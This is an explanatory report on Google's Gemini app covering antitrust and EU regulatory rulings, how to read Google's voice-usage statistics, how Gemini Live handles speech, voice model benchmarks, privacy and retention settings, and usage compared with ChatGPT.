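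The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the government filed its final brief on 21 October, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027. The judgment remains in force in the meantime, but the two sides are still arguing about how to carry it out. Google told Mehta's court in the autumn that enforcers wanted measures beyond his order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

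### Rival assistants on Android in the European Union

The US judgment restricts contracts, but a rival assistant can also be at a disadvantage because Android doesn't let it do everything Gemini can. The European Union has addressed this problem through its Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to let other companies use the same Android features as its own services. The act covers very large technology companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers, and it applies without a court first finding an illegal monopoly.

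In January 2026 the European Commission opened two sets of proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify what Google must do for rival AI assistants and what search data it must share. Neither involved a fine or a finding that Google had broken the law.

The Commission issued binding decisions in both cases on 16 July (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). Google must open 11 Android features to rival assistants (Sweezy, 2026, *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*). It must also share anonymised search data with competitors.

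*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) described two of the changes. People should be able to start the assistant of their choice with a spoken phrase, as they can start Gemini with "Hey Google". Other assistants should also be able to carry out actions inside apps, as Gemini can on some phones.

The decision should make choosing another assistant in Android's settings more useful, because people who switch would no longer lose features that only Gemini has. But if Gemini is still the preselected assistant, people have to know about an alternative and install it before they can benefit.

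The decision could still affect many people. Android runs on about 60% of smartphones in the European Union, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same*.

Google strongly opposed the decision, warning that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass protections built into the phone and put users' security at risk. Google already accepts some of the same risks with Gemini's screen automation, so its stronger argument is that it can test and correct its own assistant but has less control over other companies' products.

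News reports differ slightly on the deadlines. Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) gives June 2027 for the Android changes and the end of 2026 for the search data. Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants* gives July 2027 and January 2027. On either schedule, the Android changes can't have affected Gemini's first billion users.

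### Monthly users under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 is a separate law that deals mainly with illegal content and other risks on online services. Whether its strictest rules apply to a service depends on how many people use it, so the law has to define a user. It uses the term "active recipient" and defines it differently for different types of service.

On an online platform, such as a social network, an active recipient is someone who posts something or is exposed to what others have posted. On a search engine, it is someone who enters a query and is shown results from its index. A person counts after one such use in a month, even without an account. Companies must publish their average monthly number of active recipients in the EU over the past six months, and update it at least twice a year. Where possible, they should leave out bots and count a person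 who uses both the website and the app as one recipient.

The Commission can designate a service as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Lawmakers reasoned that problems on a service of that size could affect society as a whole. The owner of a designated service must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

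Google has published EU user totals for Search, YouTube, Maps, the Play Store and Google Shopping, but it does not appear to publish one for the Gemini app. The EU has about 5.5% of the world's population, and the same share of a billion users would be 55 million people. Gemini could therefore be above the threshold if all its users counted, but its actual EU share is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the Act's definitions fit a chatbot. Gemini mostly writes new answers for one person at a time, whereas an online platform spreads its users' posts to the public. When Gemini looks something up on the web, it works more like a search engine.

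OpenAI has published figures only for ChatGPT's search feature. It reported an average of about 120 million monthly active recipients in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. The Commission said it was assessing whether to designate the service.

If Google counted Gemini's users in the same way, it would include only people whose requests led to a web search. Someone who uses Gemini only to set timers would count toward the billion monthly users but not toward the EU total.

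## What the 63% voice figure does and does not show

In its August announcement, Google wrote that 63% of users "now talk directly to Gemini, including more 'voice only' users". If the percentage applies to all monthly users, that is about 630 million people. The figure probably includes people who set timers by voice.

Google used "talk" to mean speaking aloud, not typing. Two weeks later, Joshi (2026) wrote in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* that 63% of users "talk to Gemini out loud". Google did not say over what period it counted these users, how often they had to speak, or what the percentage had been before. It also gave no share for "voice only" users, so their number could have risen from one million to two million or from 100 million to 200 million.

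It isn't clear what counts as talking in the 63% figure. People can press the app's microphone button to dictate a request, say "Hey Google", or hold a conversation in Gemini Live. Someone who dictates one question and reads the answer on the screen may count the same as someone who talks to Gemini for an hour a day.

### A share of users, not of requests

Google counted "voice only" users as part of the 63%, so the others in that group must also use the app in some other way, presumably by typing in most cases. Several reports wrongly took the figure to mean that people speak to Gemini more than they type. The Next Web, for example, wrote that about 63% of users "talk to it rather than type".

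*Gemini Passes 1 Billion Monthly Users* (Whitehead, 2026) called voice "Now the Dominant Way People Use It" in its headline. Enterprise DNA (2026), in drawing lessons for businesses, described voice "as the default". Both descriptions would need evidence about how many requests are spoken, but Google published only the share of people who use voice.

The share of users who talk to Gemini can be very different from the share of requests that are spoken. Suppose 1,000 people each send Gemini 20 requests in a month. If 630 of them speak two requests and type the other 18, while the remaining 370 type everything, then 63% of users talk to Gemini, but only 6.3% of requests (1,260 of 20,000) are spoken.

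The table shows how the result changes if the same 630 people speak more or fewer of their 20 requests.

| Spoken requests per voice user | Spoken share of all requests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 31.5% |
| 16 | 50.4% |
| 20 | 63% |

In this example, voice becomes the more common way to send a request only if the people who use it speak at least 16 of their 20 requests. If they used Gemini more than everyone else, they could speak a smaller share of their requests and still reach half of the total. For example, if the 630 sent 30 requests each and the others sent 10, the 630 would need to speak 18 of their 30. If they spoke all 30, voice would account for 84% of requests. Google's figure is therefore compatible with voice being anything from a rarely used extra to the main way of using the app.

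The missing period and threshold matter just as much. Suppose instead that all users speak 5% of their requests, at random. The chance that someone who sends 20 requests in a month speaks at least once is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%,

which is almost exactly Google's figure. If the same people send five requests in a week, only about 23% of them speak in that week. If Google counted only people who spoke at least three times in the month, the share would be about 8%. All three percentages describe the same habits.

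Google could probably settle the question easily. It published the share of school-related requests that include an attachment, so it can sort at least some requests by type.

### Evidence from ChatGPT, AI Mode and surveys

OpenAI has published a similar figure for ChatGPT that specifies a time period. According to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week "using features like Voice and Dictation". ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February and reached a billion in July, so roughly 15% to 17% of its weekly users used voice.

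Gemini's 63% is about four times ChatGPT's 15%, but part of the difference may come from comparing a monthly figure with a weekly one. If a new random 15% of ChatGPT's users spoke each week, about 48% would speak at least once in four weeks. The real monthly share is probably much lower, because many of the same people are likely to speak every week. Gemini also has an advantage because it answers "Hey Google" on most new Android phones.

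OpenAI describes voice as a possible future primary interface, not as the main way people use AI today. Atty Eleti, who leads the ChatGPT Voice product, said the company's new models could "over time" make voice "kind of the primary interface to computing", according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026).

In May 2026, Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* reported that more than one in six U.S. queries in AI Mode were "non-text", a category that includes voice, images and video. Voice alone must therefore have a smaller share. Searches with images were growing by more than 40% a month.

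*How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026) summarises the result as one in six "searches in the U.S.", which readers could take to mean all Google searches. The full document limits the figure to AI Mode.

AI Mode has a different audience from the Gemini app and does not answer "Hey Google", so people may well speak to Gemini more. The figure does show that Americans type most of their questions to AI Mode, a similar Google product.

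Surveys of Americans also suggest that typing is still more common. Kaye (2026), of the AI company Inflection AI, surveyed 1,000 people who had used a chatbot in the previous week. Kaye concluded in *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* that the typical user was "typing far more than talking", but gave no percentage.

That survey may have missed some of the people in Google's 63%. Everyone in it spoke English as their main language and took online surveys for money, so they were probably comfortable with a keyboard or touchscreen. They also had to say they had used "a chatbot, like Claude or ChatGPT". Someone who only asks their phone to call home may not think of that as using a chatbot.

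In a June survey of 2,261 US consumers, on average 18% said voice on a phone was the easiest way to use generative AI and 14% chose a smart speaker, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody's Talking*. Touchscreens were the most popular choice. The survey measured what people found easiest rather than what they did, and someone who prefers typing may still speak to Gemini while cooking.

A study by the company Iris Flex found a much closer result for apps. CXM's *Americans prefer chit-chat with AI over tapping and typing* reported that about 37% of Americans were comfortable speaking to apps to get things done and 40% were comfortable typing. Despite the headline, speech had a clear lead only for smart home devices and car dashboards.

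None of this evidence covers Gemini's users worldwide, and habits in the United States may be unusual. But the closest comparisons suggest that voice isn't the main way people use the Gemini app, and there is no good evidence that it is. If Google's count is right, most users speak to Gemini at least occasionally.

### Why so many people speak to Gemini

Google Assistant probably explains much of the 63% voice figure. When Gemini became available as an assistant on Android, Google's *Gemini's latest updates* listed timers, phone calls and smart home controls among the voice features Gemini would take over. People who already spoke these commands had no reason to start typing them.

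Assistant had 500 million monthly users in 2020. If half of them had moved to Gemini by August 2026, still used voice and were included in Google's count, they would make up about 40% of the 630 million voice users. Google has not said how many moved. The share of users who speak may also have risen after Google removed Assistant from phones in September.

Speaking can also be faster than typing, most obviously for short requests and when someone's hands are busy. Joshi called speaking "often the quickest way to get help with Gemini".

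Some people may speak to Gemini because they are using it where typing is unsafe, difficult or impossible, such as in a car, on a watch or through headphones. The Iris Flex study supports this explanation. It found that 56% of Americans said they were likely to speak to smart home devices and car dashboards, compared with 31% who said they were likely to touch them.

The evidence on headphones is less direct. In Kaye's survey, 72% of chatbot users had worn wireless earbuds or headphones in the previous week. Many could have talked to an assistant through them, but this result doesn't show how many did.

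About a third of Americans have a smart speaker, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Speakers may contribute less to the 63% than they seem to, because Google leaves them off its list of Gemini apps. But using one may still get people used to giving spoken commands, including to their phones.

Voice can also make Gemini usable for people who find typing hard, for example because of poor eyesight, arthritis or difficulty with spelling. They could be an important part of the "voice only" group, but Google's announcement contains no figures on them, so nobody outside Google can tell how large a part.

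Language is another likely reason, especially in India. To type Hindi on a phone, people need a keyboard for its script or have to spell the words in Latin letters, and speaking avoids both. Google's *Bringing AI to every Indian across our products* says that more people use voice search in India than in any other country, and Google's *Supercharging Search for India* calls Indians its "largest user base for both voice and visual search". These statements are about Search, but the same people may have brought the habit to Gemini.

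India could rank first in total voice use because of its large population, even if its people were no more likely to use voice than people elsewhere. Google has not said how many of Gemini's users live in India, so the country's effect on the 63% figure is unknown.

In June 2026, Google updated the app's microphone button so that people can speak in any of more than 70 languages without changing a setting, and can mix languages within a sentence. Gemini seemed to understand a mixture of Hindi and English when Gangwar (2026) tried it for *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users*.

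That update came out less than two months before Google published the 63% figure, so it had little time to affect it. A newer speech recognition model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, came too late to affect the figure. Google began adding the model to the Gemini app and Gemini Live on 26 August, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (McNeal, 2026).

### The 66 regional voices

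Google's announcements about dialects are easy to confuse with these improvements. In August, Woodward said the app would get more than 60 "new regional dialects soon", as Li reported. Search Engine Journal described them as an expansion of voice input, which would mean that Gemini would be able to understand speech in more dialects.

The regional voices that Google released on 16 November are for Gemini's replies. *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) announced 66 of them for Android and iOS. They cover US, UK and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean, according to *Google expands Gemini's voice options with 66 new regional accents* (Keverenge, 2026).

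The United Kingdom alone has more than ten accents, including Geordie (Newcastle), Scouse (Liverpool) and Brummie (Birmingham). A person from Newcastle can now hear answers in a Geordie voice, but the release doesn't mean that Gemini understands Geordie speakers any better.

"Accent" is also more accurate than "dialect" here. A dialect has its own words and grammar, whereas Google worked with native speakers on pronunciation, pitch and rhythm. Keverenge contrasted this with the doorbell company Ring, which used local slang in some of its Scottish greetings.

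Gemini's new accents can't help explain the 63% figure because they arrived three months after it. Familiar voices might encourage more people to talk to Gemini, though the right one can be hard to find because Google doesn't label the voices by region. Someone who types every request can also hear the new accents, since Gemini uses the chosen voice to read written answers aloud.

### Busy parents

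Google also said that "busy parents are 43% more likely to use voice for everyday tasks". It did not say how it identified parents, what counted as busy, or whom it compared them with. The Next Web's report added "than other users". That is a natural reading, but Google could also have compared them with adults who have no children, or with less busy parents.

"43% more likely" is a relative difference, so it doesn't mean that 43% of parents use voice. If 20% of the comparison group use voice for everyday tasks, about 29% of busy parents do. If the comparison group's share is 60%, the parents' share is about 86%. The comparison group's share can't be higher than about 70%, because the parents' share would then exceed 100%.

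The claim is plausible, since a parent who is carrying a child or making dinner has good reason to speak instead of type. But without either group's percentage, the claim can't show whether most parents use voice for such tasks.

### Cameras and shared screens

People also use the camera or share their screen in one in five Gemini Live interactions. Google says this is popular with students and people doing repairs or other projects at home.

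Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* changed the figure into a share of people, reporting that one in five "use a camera or screen share". If every Live user turned on the camera one time in five, 100% of them would be camera users.

The figure also excludes everything people do outside Gemini Live. Google has not published Live's share of all interactions with the app, but if it were a tenth, Live interactions with a camera or shared screen would make up only 2% of the total.

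Google also hasn't explained whether an "interaction" is a whole conversation or a single exchange within one. Search Engine Journal treated the figure as a share of sessions. If that is right, a twenty-minute conversation could count even if the person turned on the camera for only ten seconds.

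## How a spoken conversation with Gemini works

The Gemini app handles speech in two main ways. When someone dictates a request with the microphone button, a speech recognition program turns it into text, and a Gemini model answers it like a typed request. Gemini Live uses a native audio model, which takes in speech and produces speech directly.

Google changed the model behind Gemini Live at least three times in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live arrived in March. *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026) reported the next change in September, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced the current model on 2 December.

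Most of the technical details come from Google's documents for the Live API, a service that lets other companies build voice products on these models. The Gemini app may use different settings.

### From "Hey Google" to the reply

Imagine that someone says "Hey Google", starts a Live conversation and asks, "Is the pharmacy on Mill Road… still open?"

While Gemini is in standby, a small program on the phone checks incoming sound for the wake phrase. It runs on the phone so that the phone doesn't have to send Google everything the microphone picks up. The program scores how closely each short stretch of sound resembles "Hey Google", and a high enough score activates Gemini. A television can start Gemini by accident if Google sets the required score too low, and people have to repeat themselves if it is too high.

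The program makes so many checks that some mistakes are almost inevitable. At ten checks a second, it would make 576,000 in a 16-hour day. Even if the program were wrong only once in a million checks, it would start Gemini by accident about every two days.

During the Live conversation, the app keeps a connection to Google's servers open so that sound can travel both ways. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies 16,000 measurements of the incoming sound per second, at 16 bits each, which comes to just under 2 megabytes a minute. Replies use 24,000 measurements a second, which preserves more of the high frequencies in the voice. The app sends sound continuously, so the server already has "Is the pharmacy" before the person reaches "Mill Road".

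The server must then determine when the person has finished speaking. It uses voice activity detection, which distinguishes speech from silence and ends the turn after a long enough gap. The sample code in Google Cloud's developer guide *Live API によるインタラクティブな会話* requires 20 milliseconds of speech to start a turn and 100 milliseconds of silence to end it.

With that setting, Gemini could treat the pause after "Mill Road" as the end of the turn and reply to half a question. Waiting for 800 milliseconds of silence would probably prevent this, but it would delay every reply by another 700 milliseconds. Developers can also turn off automatic detection and let their app mark the start and end of each turn, for example when the user presses and releases a button.

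The model converts the sound into tokens and processes them together with the earlier conversation. It generates its answer piece by piece, and the server sends the first piece before the model has finished the rest. The amount of conversation a model can take into account has grown. Google Cloud's *Live API* listed a limit of 32,000 tokens in June 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* lists 131,072.

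People can interrupt Gemini by speaking, because the app keeps sending sound during the reply. When the server detects speech, it cancels the rest of the answer and signals the app to stop playing it. The conversation history keeps whatever the server had already sent. This may include a few words that the phone hadn't played yet, so Gemini could refer to something the person never heard.

### One model instead of three

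Many voice assistants use a chain of three programs. The first turns speech into text, the second, a language model, writes an answer, and the third reads it aloud. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* calls this a cascaded system. One of its examples, from the company Deepgram, uses Nova-3 to recognise speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to write the answer and Aura-2 to speak it.

The chain loses anything the transcript leaves out. "I'm fine" looks the same in writing whether the speaker sounds cheerful or close to tears. Mistakes also carry forward, because the language model has no recording to check if the first program writes "fifty" when someone said "fifteen". Each program also adds some delay, although developers can reduce it by starting one program before the previous one has finished.

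A native audio model works from the sound itself. According to Google Cloud's *Live API*, the same words can lead to a very different conversation depending on how someone says them, and the model can ignore other people talking nearby. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a paper on testing speech models, also lists richer control of intonation, more faithful preservation of emotion and shorter delays as advantages of this design.

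But the older chain has advantages. A developer can choose the strongest available language model, replace one program without changing the others, and read the transcript to find where an answer went wrong. Early native audio models also reasoned much worse from speech than language models did from text. In December 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 92% of the questions in a test called Big Bench Audio in writing, but only 66% when both the questions and its answers were spoken.

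### Speed and accuracy

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, created Big Bench Audio to measure how much reasoning ability native audio models might lose. The company's *语音到语音基准测试方法论* describes 1,000 spoken questions in four categories of 250, based on a set of difficult written questions. In one category, the model must judge whether a logical argument is valid. The recordings use 23 synthetic voices. The model answers aloud, and another AI model compares that answer with the correct one.

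By 2026, native audio models could answer nearly all the questions correctly, but only if they took time to reason. Developers can choose how much a model reasons before it speaks.

| Model | Amount of reasoning | Correct answers | Delay before speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | High | 95.9% | 2,980 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Minimal | 70.5% | 960 ms |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | High | 96.6% | 2,330 ms |
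| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 71.8% | 1,120 ms |

The Gemini figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. Those for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 come from *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, which gives both models 96.6% at high reasoning. With 1,000 questions, a score near 96% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so small differences between scores mean little. The reasoning setting has a much larger effect, as both models gave at least seven times as many wrong answers at the minimal setting as at the high one.

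Even the faster setting is slow for a conversation. People usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns, and *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* says real-time use benefits from delays under 500 milliseconds.

Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 390 milliseconds, less than a third of the time Gemini 3.8 Live took, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026). *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that this is the time until the model starts to speak, not until it finishes a task.

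The 390 milliseconds start when the model receives the request. The person also has to wait for the server to detect that they have finished speaking and for sound to travel across the network. If the server waits for 100 milliseconds of silence, the total is 490 milliseconds plus any network delay. Developers can also give Gemini 4 Live more time to reason about difficult questions, so some answers may arrive more slowly than those in simple conversation.

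### Cameras, shared screens and other tools

If someone turns on the camera or shares their screen in Gemini Live, the model receives images along with the sound. Google Cloud specifies one image per second for the Live API. One image is enough to read a label or identify a plant, but the model can miss something that happens between two images. A warning light that flashes once for 200 milliseconds has a one in five chance of appearing in an image.

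Gemini 4 Live can also start speaking when the view changes, without waiting for a question. Google offers this as a preview that developers have to turn on. Aira, a company that helps blind and low-vision people understand their surroundings, is testing a prototype that points out objects as they come into view. 凤凰网科技 reported that the small test runs alongside Aira's human assistance, which is a sensible precaution because a blind person may be unable to tell when the model has missed something.

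Gemini often needs other software to answer a question. For example, its training data can't show whether a pharmacy is open today. The model can write a structured request for a web search. Google's software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which uses it in the spoken reply. The same method lets Gemini set timers, send messages or start a task in another app.

Older voice systems often went silent while they waited for a result. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* that Gemini 3.8 Live can keep talking while tools run in the background. It can also acknowledge a request with a phrase such as "let me check that". This makes the wait less awkward, but a model can start speaking quickly without being any closer to an answer.

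Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), which describes the model of that name, includes results from a test of tool use called ComplexFuncBench Audio. The model has to book travel by making a series of requests, each of which may depend on the result of the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8%, up from 71.5% for the December 2025 version of its predecessor. The original test was written, and Google generated the speech for it, so the result may not reflect how well the model copes with hesitant speakers or background noise.

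### Tests that are closer to real conversations

Big Bench Audio consists of single, clear questions, but in a real conversation people change their minds, refer to something they said five minutes earlier and talk over each other. Models do much worse on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether they can follow instructions, stay consistent, use earlier parts of a long conversation and handle corrections such as "at six, no, make it seven".

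The AI company Scale AI ran the test on seven models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest score, but it was only 36.1% with high reasoning and 26.8% with minimal reasoning, according to Google DeepMind. The same model answered almost every question on Big Bench Audio correctly.

Google DeepMind also describes Big Bench Audio as a test of skills such as recognising natural sounds and identifying accents, but this doesn't match Artificial Analysis' description of the questions. Artificial Analysis built and ran the test, so its description is more reliable. The high score is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini understands different accents.

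Another test, τ-Voice, has the model act as a customer service agent. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜* defines the score as the share of simulated cases that the model resolves. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 68.6%, and only 35.1% on a version about banking, according to Wheatley. McNeal reported that the newest model, Gemini 4 Live, scored 79.6% on the second version of τ-Voice. The simulated callers want a company to solve a problem, so their requests are probably harder than most of what people ask Gemini at home.

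#### Accents and noise

Google says its models handle noise better than before. Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* says the model filters out background sounds such as traffic and television, but gives no score for the improvement. Big Bench Audio, which uses synthetic voices, doesn't measure it either.

Newer tests are designed to include more realistic speech. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) argues that many older speech tests have become too easy to reveal the problems people still encounter. Real World VoiceEQ tests models on speech with different accents, emotions and background noise, which expose recognition errors that simpler tests miss.

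The results also showed that some speech models relied mostly on the speaker's words, even though they had access to the voice. A native audio model can in principle distinguish a cheerful "I'm fine" from a distressed one, but developers still have to test whether it does and whether it responds appropriately.

#### Interruptions

To handle interruptions well, a model has to stop talking when the user wants to speak but continue when they only cough or say "mm-hm". It also has to wait when the user pauses mid-sentence. A test called Full Duplex Bench measures this kind of turn-taking. "Full duplex" means that both sides can talk and listen at the same time, as on a telephone.

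Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its overall index of speech models in June, with a third of the score based on conversational timing, as measured by part of Full Duplex Bench. GPT-Realtime-2 led the index with 77.2%, followed by xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 with 75.7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored lower than both.

Artificial Analysis later changed how it calculates the index. Its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* now gives equal weight to reasoning, performance as an agent, people's preferences in live conversations and task completion rate. It still tests conversational timing, but no longer includes it as a separate part of the index. A model that interrupts less can still score higher if people prefer it for that reason, but a high overall score doesn't show that a model handles interruptions well.

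Wheatley reported that Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking set a new high of 82.6 on this index in September. Because the method changed, comparing that score with June's top score of 77.2% may overstate or understate how much the models improved.

### Accidental recordings and what Google keeps

When Gemini starts by accident, it can record people who never meant to talk to it. Google says a recording may begin a few seconds before activation. It may therefore include the end of a private conversation, as well as the sound the phone misidentified as "Hey Google".

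The recording can also include other people in the room. Google asks users to get permission before recording anyone in a Live chat, but users who don't know the chat is being recorded can't do that.

Two settings determine most of what happens to the data after the conversation. "Keep activity", the chat history setting, also controls whether Google uses chats to improve its services. The other, which is off by default, controls whether Google may also use the sound, video and shared screens for that purpose.

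| Data | If "Keep activity" is on | If "Keep activity" is off |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of Live chats | Google saves them for 18 months by default and uses them to improve its services | Google keeps them for up to 72 hours and doesn't use them to train its models unless the user sends feedback |
| Recordings of sound, video and shared screens | Google saves them with the chat history, but uses them to improve its services only with the user's permission | Google keeps them for up to 72 hours |
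| Chats that human reviewers have read | Google keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat history | Google keeps them for up to three years if reviewers read them after the user sends feedback |

Even if someone doesn't let Google use their recordings, Google may still use a transcript of the same conversation to train its models and show that transcript to human reviewers.

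Those reviewers include employees of other companies. They check whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google separates chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. A transcript can still identify someone who gave their name or address.

Users can take several steps to limit this:

- Turn off "Keep activity" in the Gemini Apps activity settings, or use a temporary chat for a single conversation.
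- Leave the setting for audio and Live recordings off. Turning it on gives Google permission to use recordings already in the history as well as new ones.
- Turn off "Hey Google" in the phone's voice settings, which prevents similar sounds from starting Gemini.
- Choose a shorter period for automatic deletion. The shortest is three months.

None of these steps completely rules out human review. Even with "Keep activity" off, Google may use reviewers to protect its users, the public and itself. Turning the setting off also makes some connected apps unavailable and prevents people from using Gemini for calls and messages on a smartwatch.

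#### The lawsuit over Google Assistant

Google Assistant also recorded people by accident. In 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 of its recordings and found 153 in which nobody had clearly said the wake phrase. The recordings came from a contractor who reviewed them for Google, which showed that outside workers could hear conversations people never meant to share. The sample doesn't show how often accidental recording happened overall.

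Users in the United States sued Google that year, accusing it of recording them without consent after accidental activations and using the recordings for targeted advertising. In January 2026, Google denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $68 million to settle the case, subject to a judge's approval. No trial was held to decide whether the accusations were true.

The case was about Google Assistant, not Gemini. Google now asks permission before it uses Gemini recordings to improve its services, but a phone can still activate by mistake when something else sounds like "Hey Google".

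### Does talking affect people differently from typing?

A voice can make a chatbot seem more like a person, and some researchers worry that users could become lonelier or too attached to it. The best-known controlled evidence comes from a trial of ChatGPT, not Gemini, that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025.

The four-week trial had 981 participants, who were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any subject. Together, the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

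Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down. The first version of the paper reported that people who used voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. This advantage was smaller among people who used the chatbot a lot, especially with the neutral voice.

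A revised, more cautious version of the paper found no significant effect of the assigned type of chatbot or conversation on the four outcomes. The trial is therefore weak evidence that voice either helps or harms people.

The trial could also have missed a small effect. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, a trial like this would reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). A smaller average change could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

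The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT, whether typing or talking, were lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence and problematic use. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to heavy or light use. Long conversations may have made some participants lonelier, or lonely people may have chosen to have longer conversations. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also couldn't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot.

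OpenAI's analysis of the conversations also found, unexpectedly, that people who typed showed more signs of emotion in their messages, on average, than people who talked. Typing may feel more private, or people may describe their feelings in more detail in writing than aloud.

These results apply best to people who have regular conversations in Gemini Live. Many others speak to Gemini only to set a timer or call a relative, and such short commands give them little chance to become attached to it. Google's newer voices also respond faster and more expressively than those in the trial, which could change how people react to them. A useful trial of Gemini would need to compare people who have long spoken conversations with people who have similar written ones, and follow both groups for more than four weeks.

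## How often people use Gemini, compared with ChatGPT

Google has not announced how many people use the Gemini app on a typical day. The only two public daily totals come from the court hearing that also revealed the app's early growth. Gemini had 9 million daily users in October 2024 and 35 million in March 2025, Schoon reported. Daily users were 10% of monthly users on both dates, even though the app almost quadrupled in size between them.

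The ratio of daily to monthly users shows how often the average person returns. Adding up the daily users over thirty days gives the total number of days on which people used the app. Dividing that by the number of monthly users gives the average per person:

average days of use in a month = 30 × (daily users ÷ monthly users).

On an average day, 10% of Gemini's monthly users opened the app, so the average user opened it on three days a month. Many people may have used it only once, and a smaller group nearly every day.

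### Daily use since 2025

Pichai said in July 2026 that daily users had tripled in a year, which allows a rough estimate of more recent use. The app had just over 450 million monthly users in July 2025. If 10% of them used it on a typical day, it had about 45 million daily users then and about 135 million a year later. That would be 14% of the 950 million monthly users in July 2026, so the average user would have used the app on just over four days a month.

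This estimate depends on the ratio in July 2025, which Google has not published. The table shows the result for three possible values.

| Ratio in July 2025 | Daily users in July 2025 | Daily users in July 2026 | Ratio in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 million | 108 million | 11% |
| 10% | 45 million | 135 million | 14% |
| 12% | 54 million | 162 million | 17% |

The increase in the ratio of daily to monthly users is more certain than the ratio itself. Daily users tripled while monthly users slightly more than doubled, so the ratio rose by about 40% whatever its starting value, and could have risen by nearly 60% if "over 450 million" monthly users meant almost 500 million. Either way, the app's growth didn't come only from people who tried it once.

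OpenAI usually reports weekly users for ChatGPT, but Google has not given a weekly total for Gemini, so the two apps cannot be compared directly on that measure. If 135 million people used Gemini each day, as estimated, it had at most 945 million weekly users, and that many only if nobody used it on more than one day in the week.

The real number must have been much lower, because some people open the app on more than one day. It would be about 630 million if all users were equally likely to open the app on any given day. If 95 million people opened it every day and the other 40 million daily users were different people each day, it would be 375 million (95 million plus seven times 40 million).

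### ChatGPT's monthly and weekly totals

An app's monthly users include its weekly users and normally others too, so an app with a billion monthly users may have far fewer weekly ones.

ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users first, in May 2026, according to a Sensor Tower estimate that Reuters reported on 2 June. The Next Web dated the milestone to 3 June, about when the news came out, and wrote that Gemini reached a billion ten weeks later. The two counts used different measures, because Sensor Tower's estimate left out the web, although The Next Web called the measure "identical".

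OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum later told The Verge that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users "some time ago" and reached a billion weekly users in July. McCallum declined to give a current monthly total, according to The Next Web. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT and Gemini both just passed 1 billion users* reproduces part of The Verge's report.

In its own posts, OpenAI didn't at first specify whether its billion users were weekly or monthly. On 31 July it wrote that its models reached "more than one billion active users", a figure that wasn't limited to ChatGPT, as quoted in CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Its 6 August post said that more than a billion people "are putting ChatGPT to work". By the end of the month, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users of ChatGPT.

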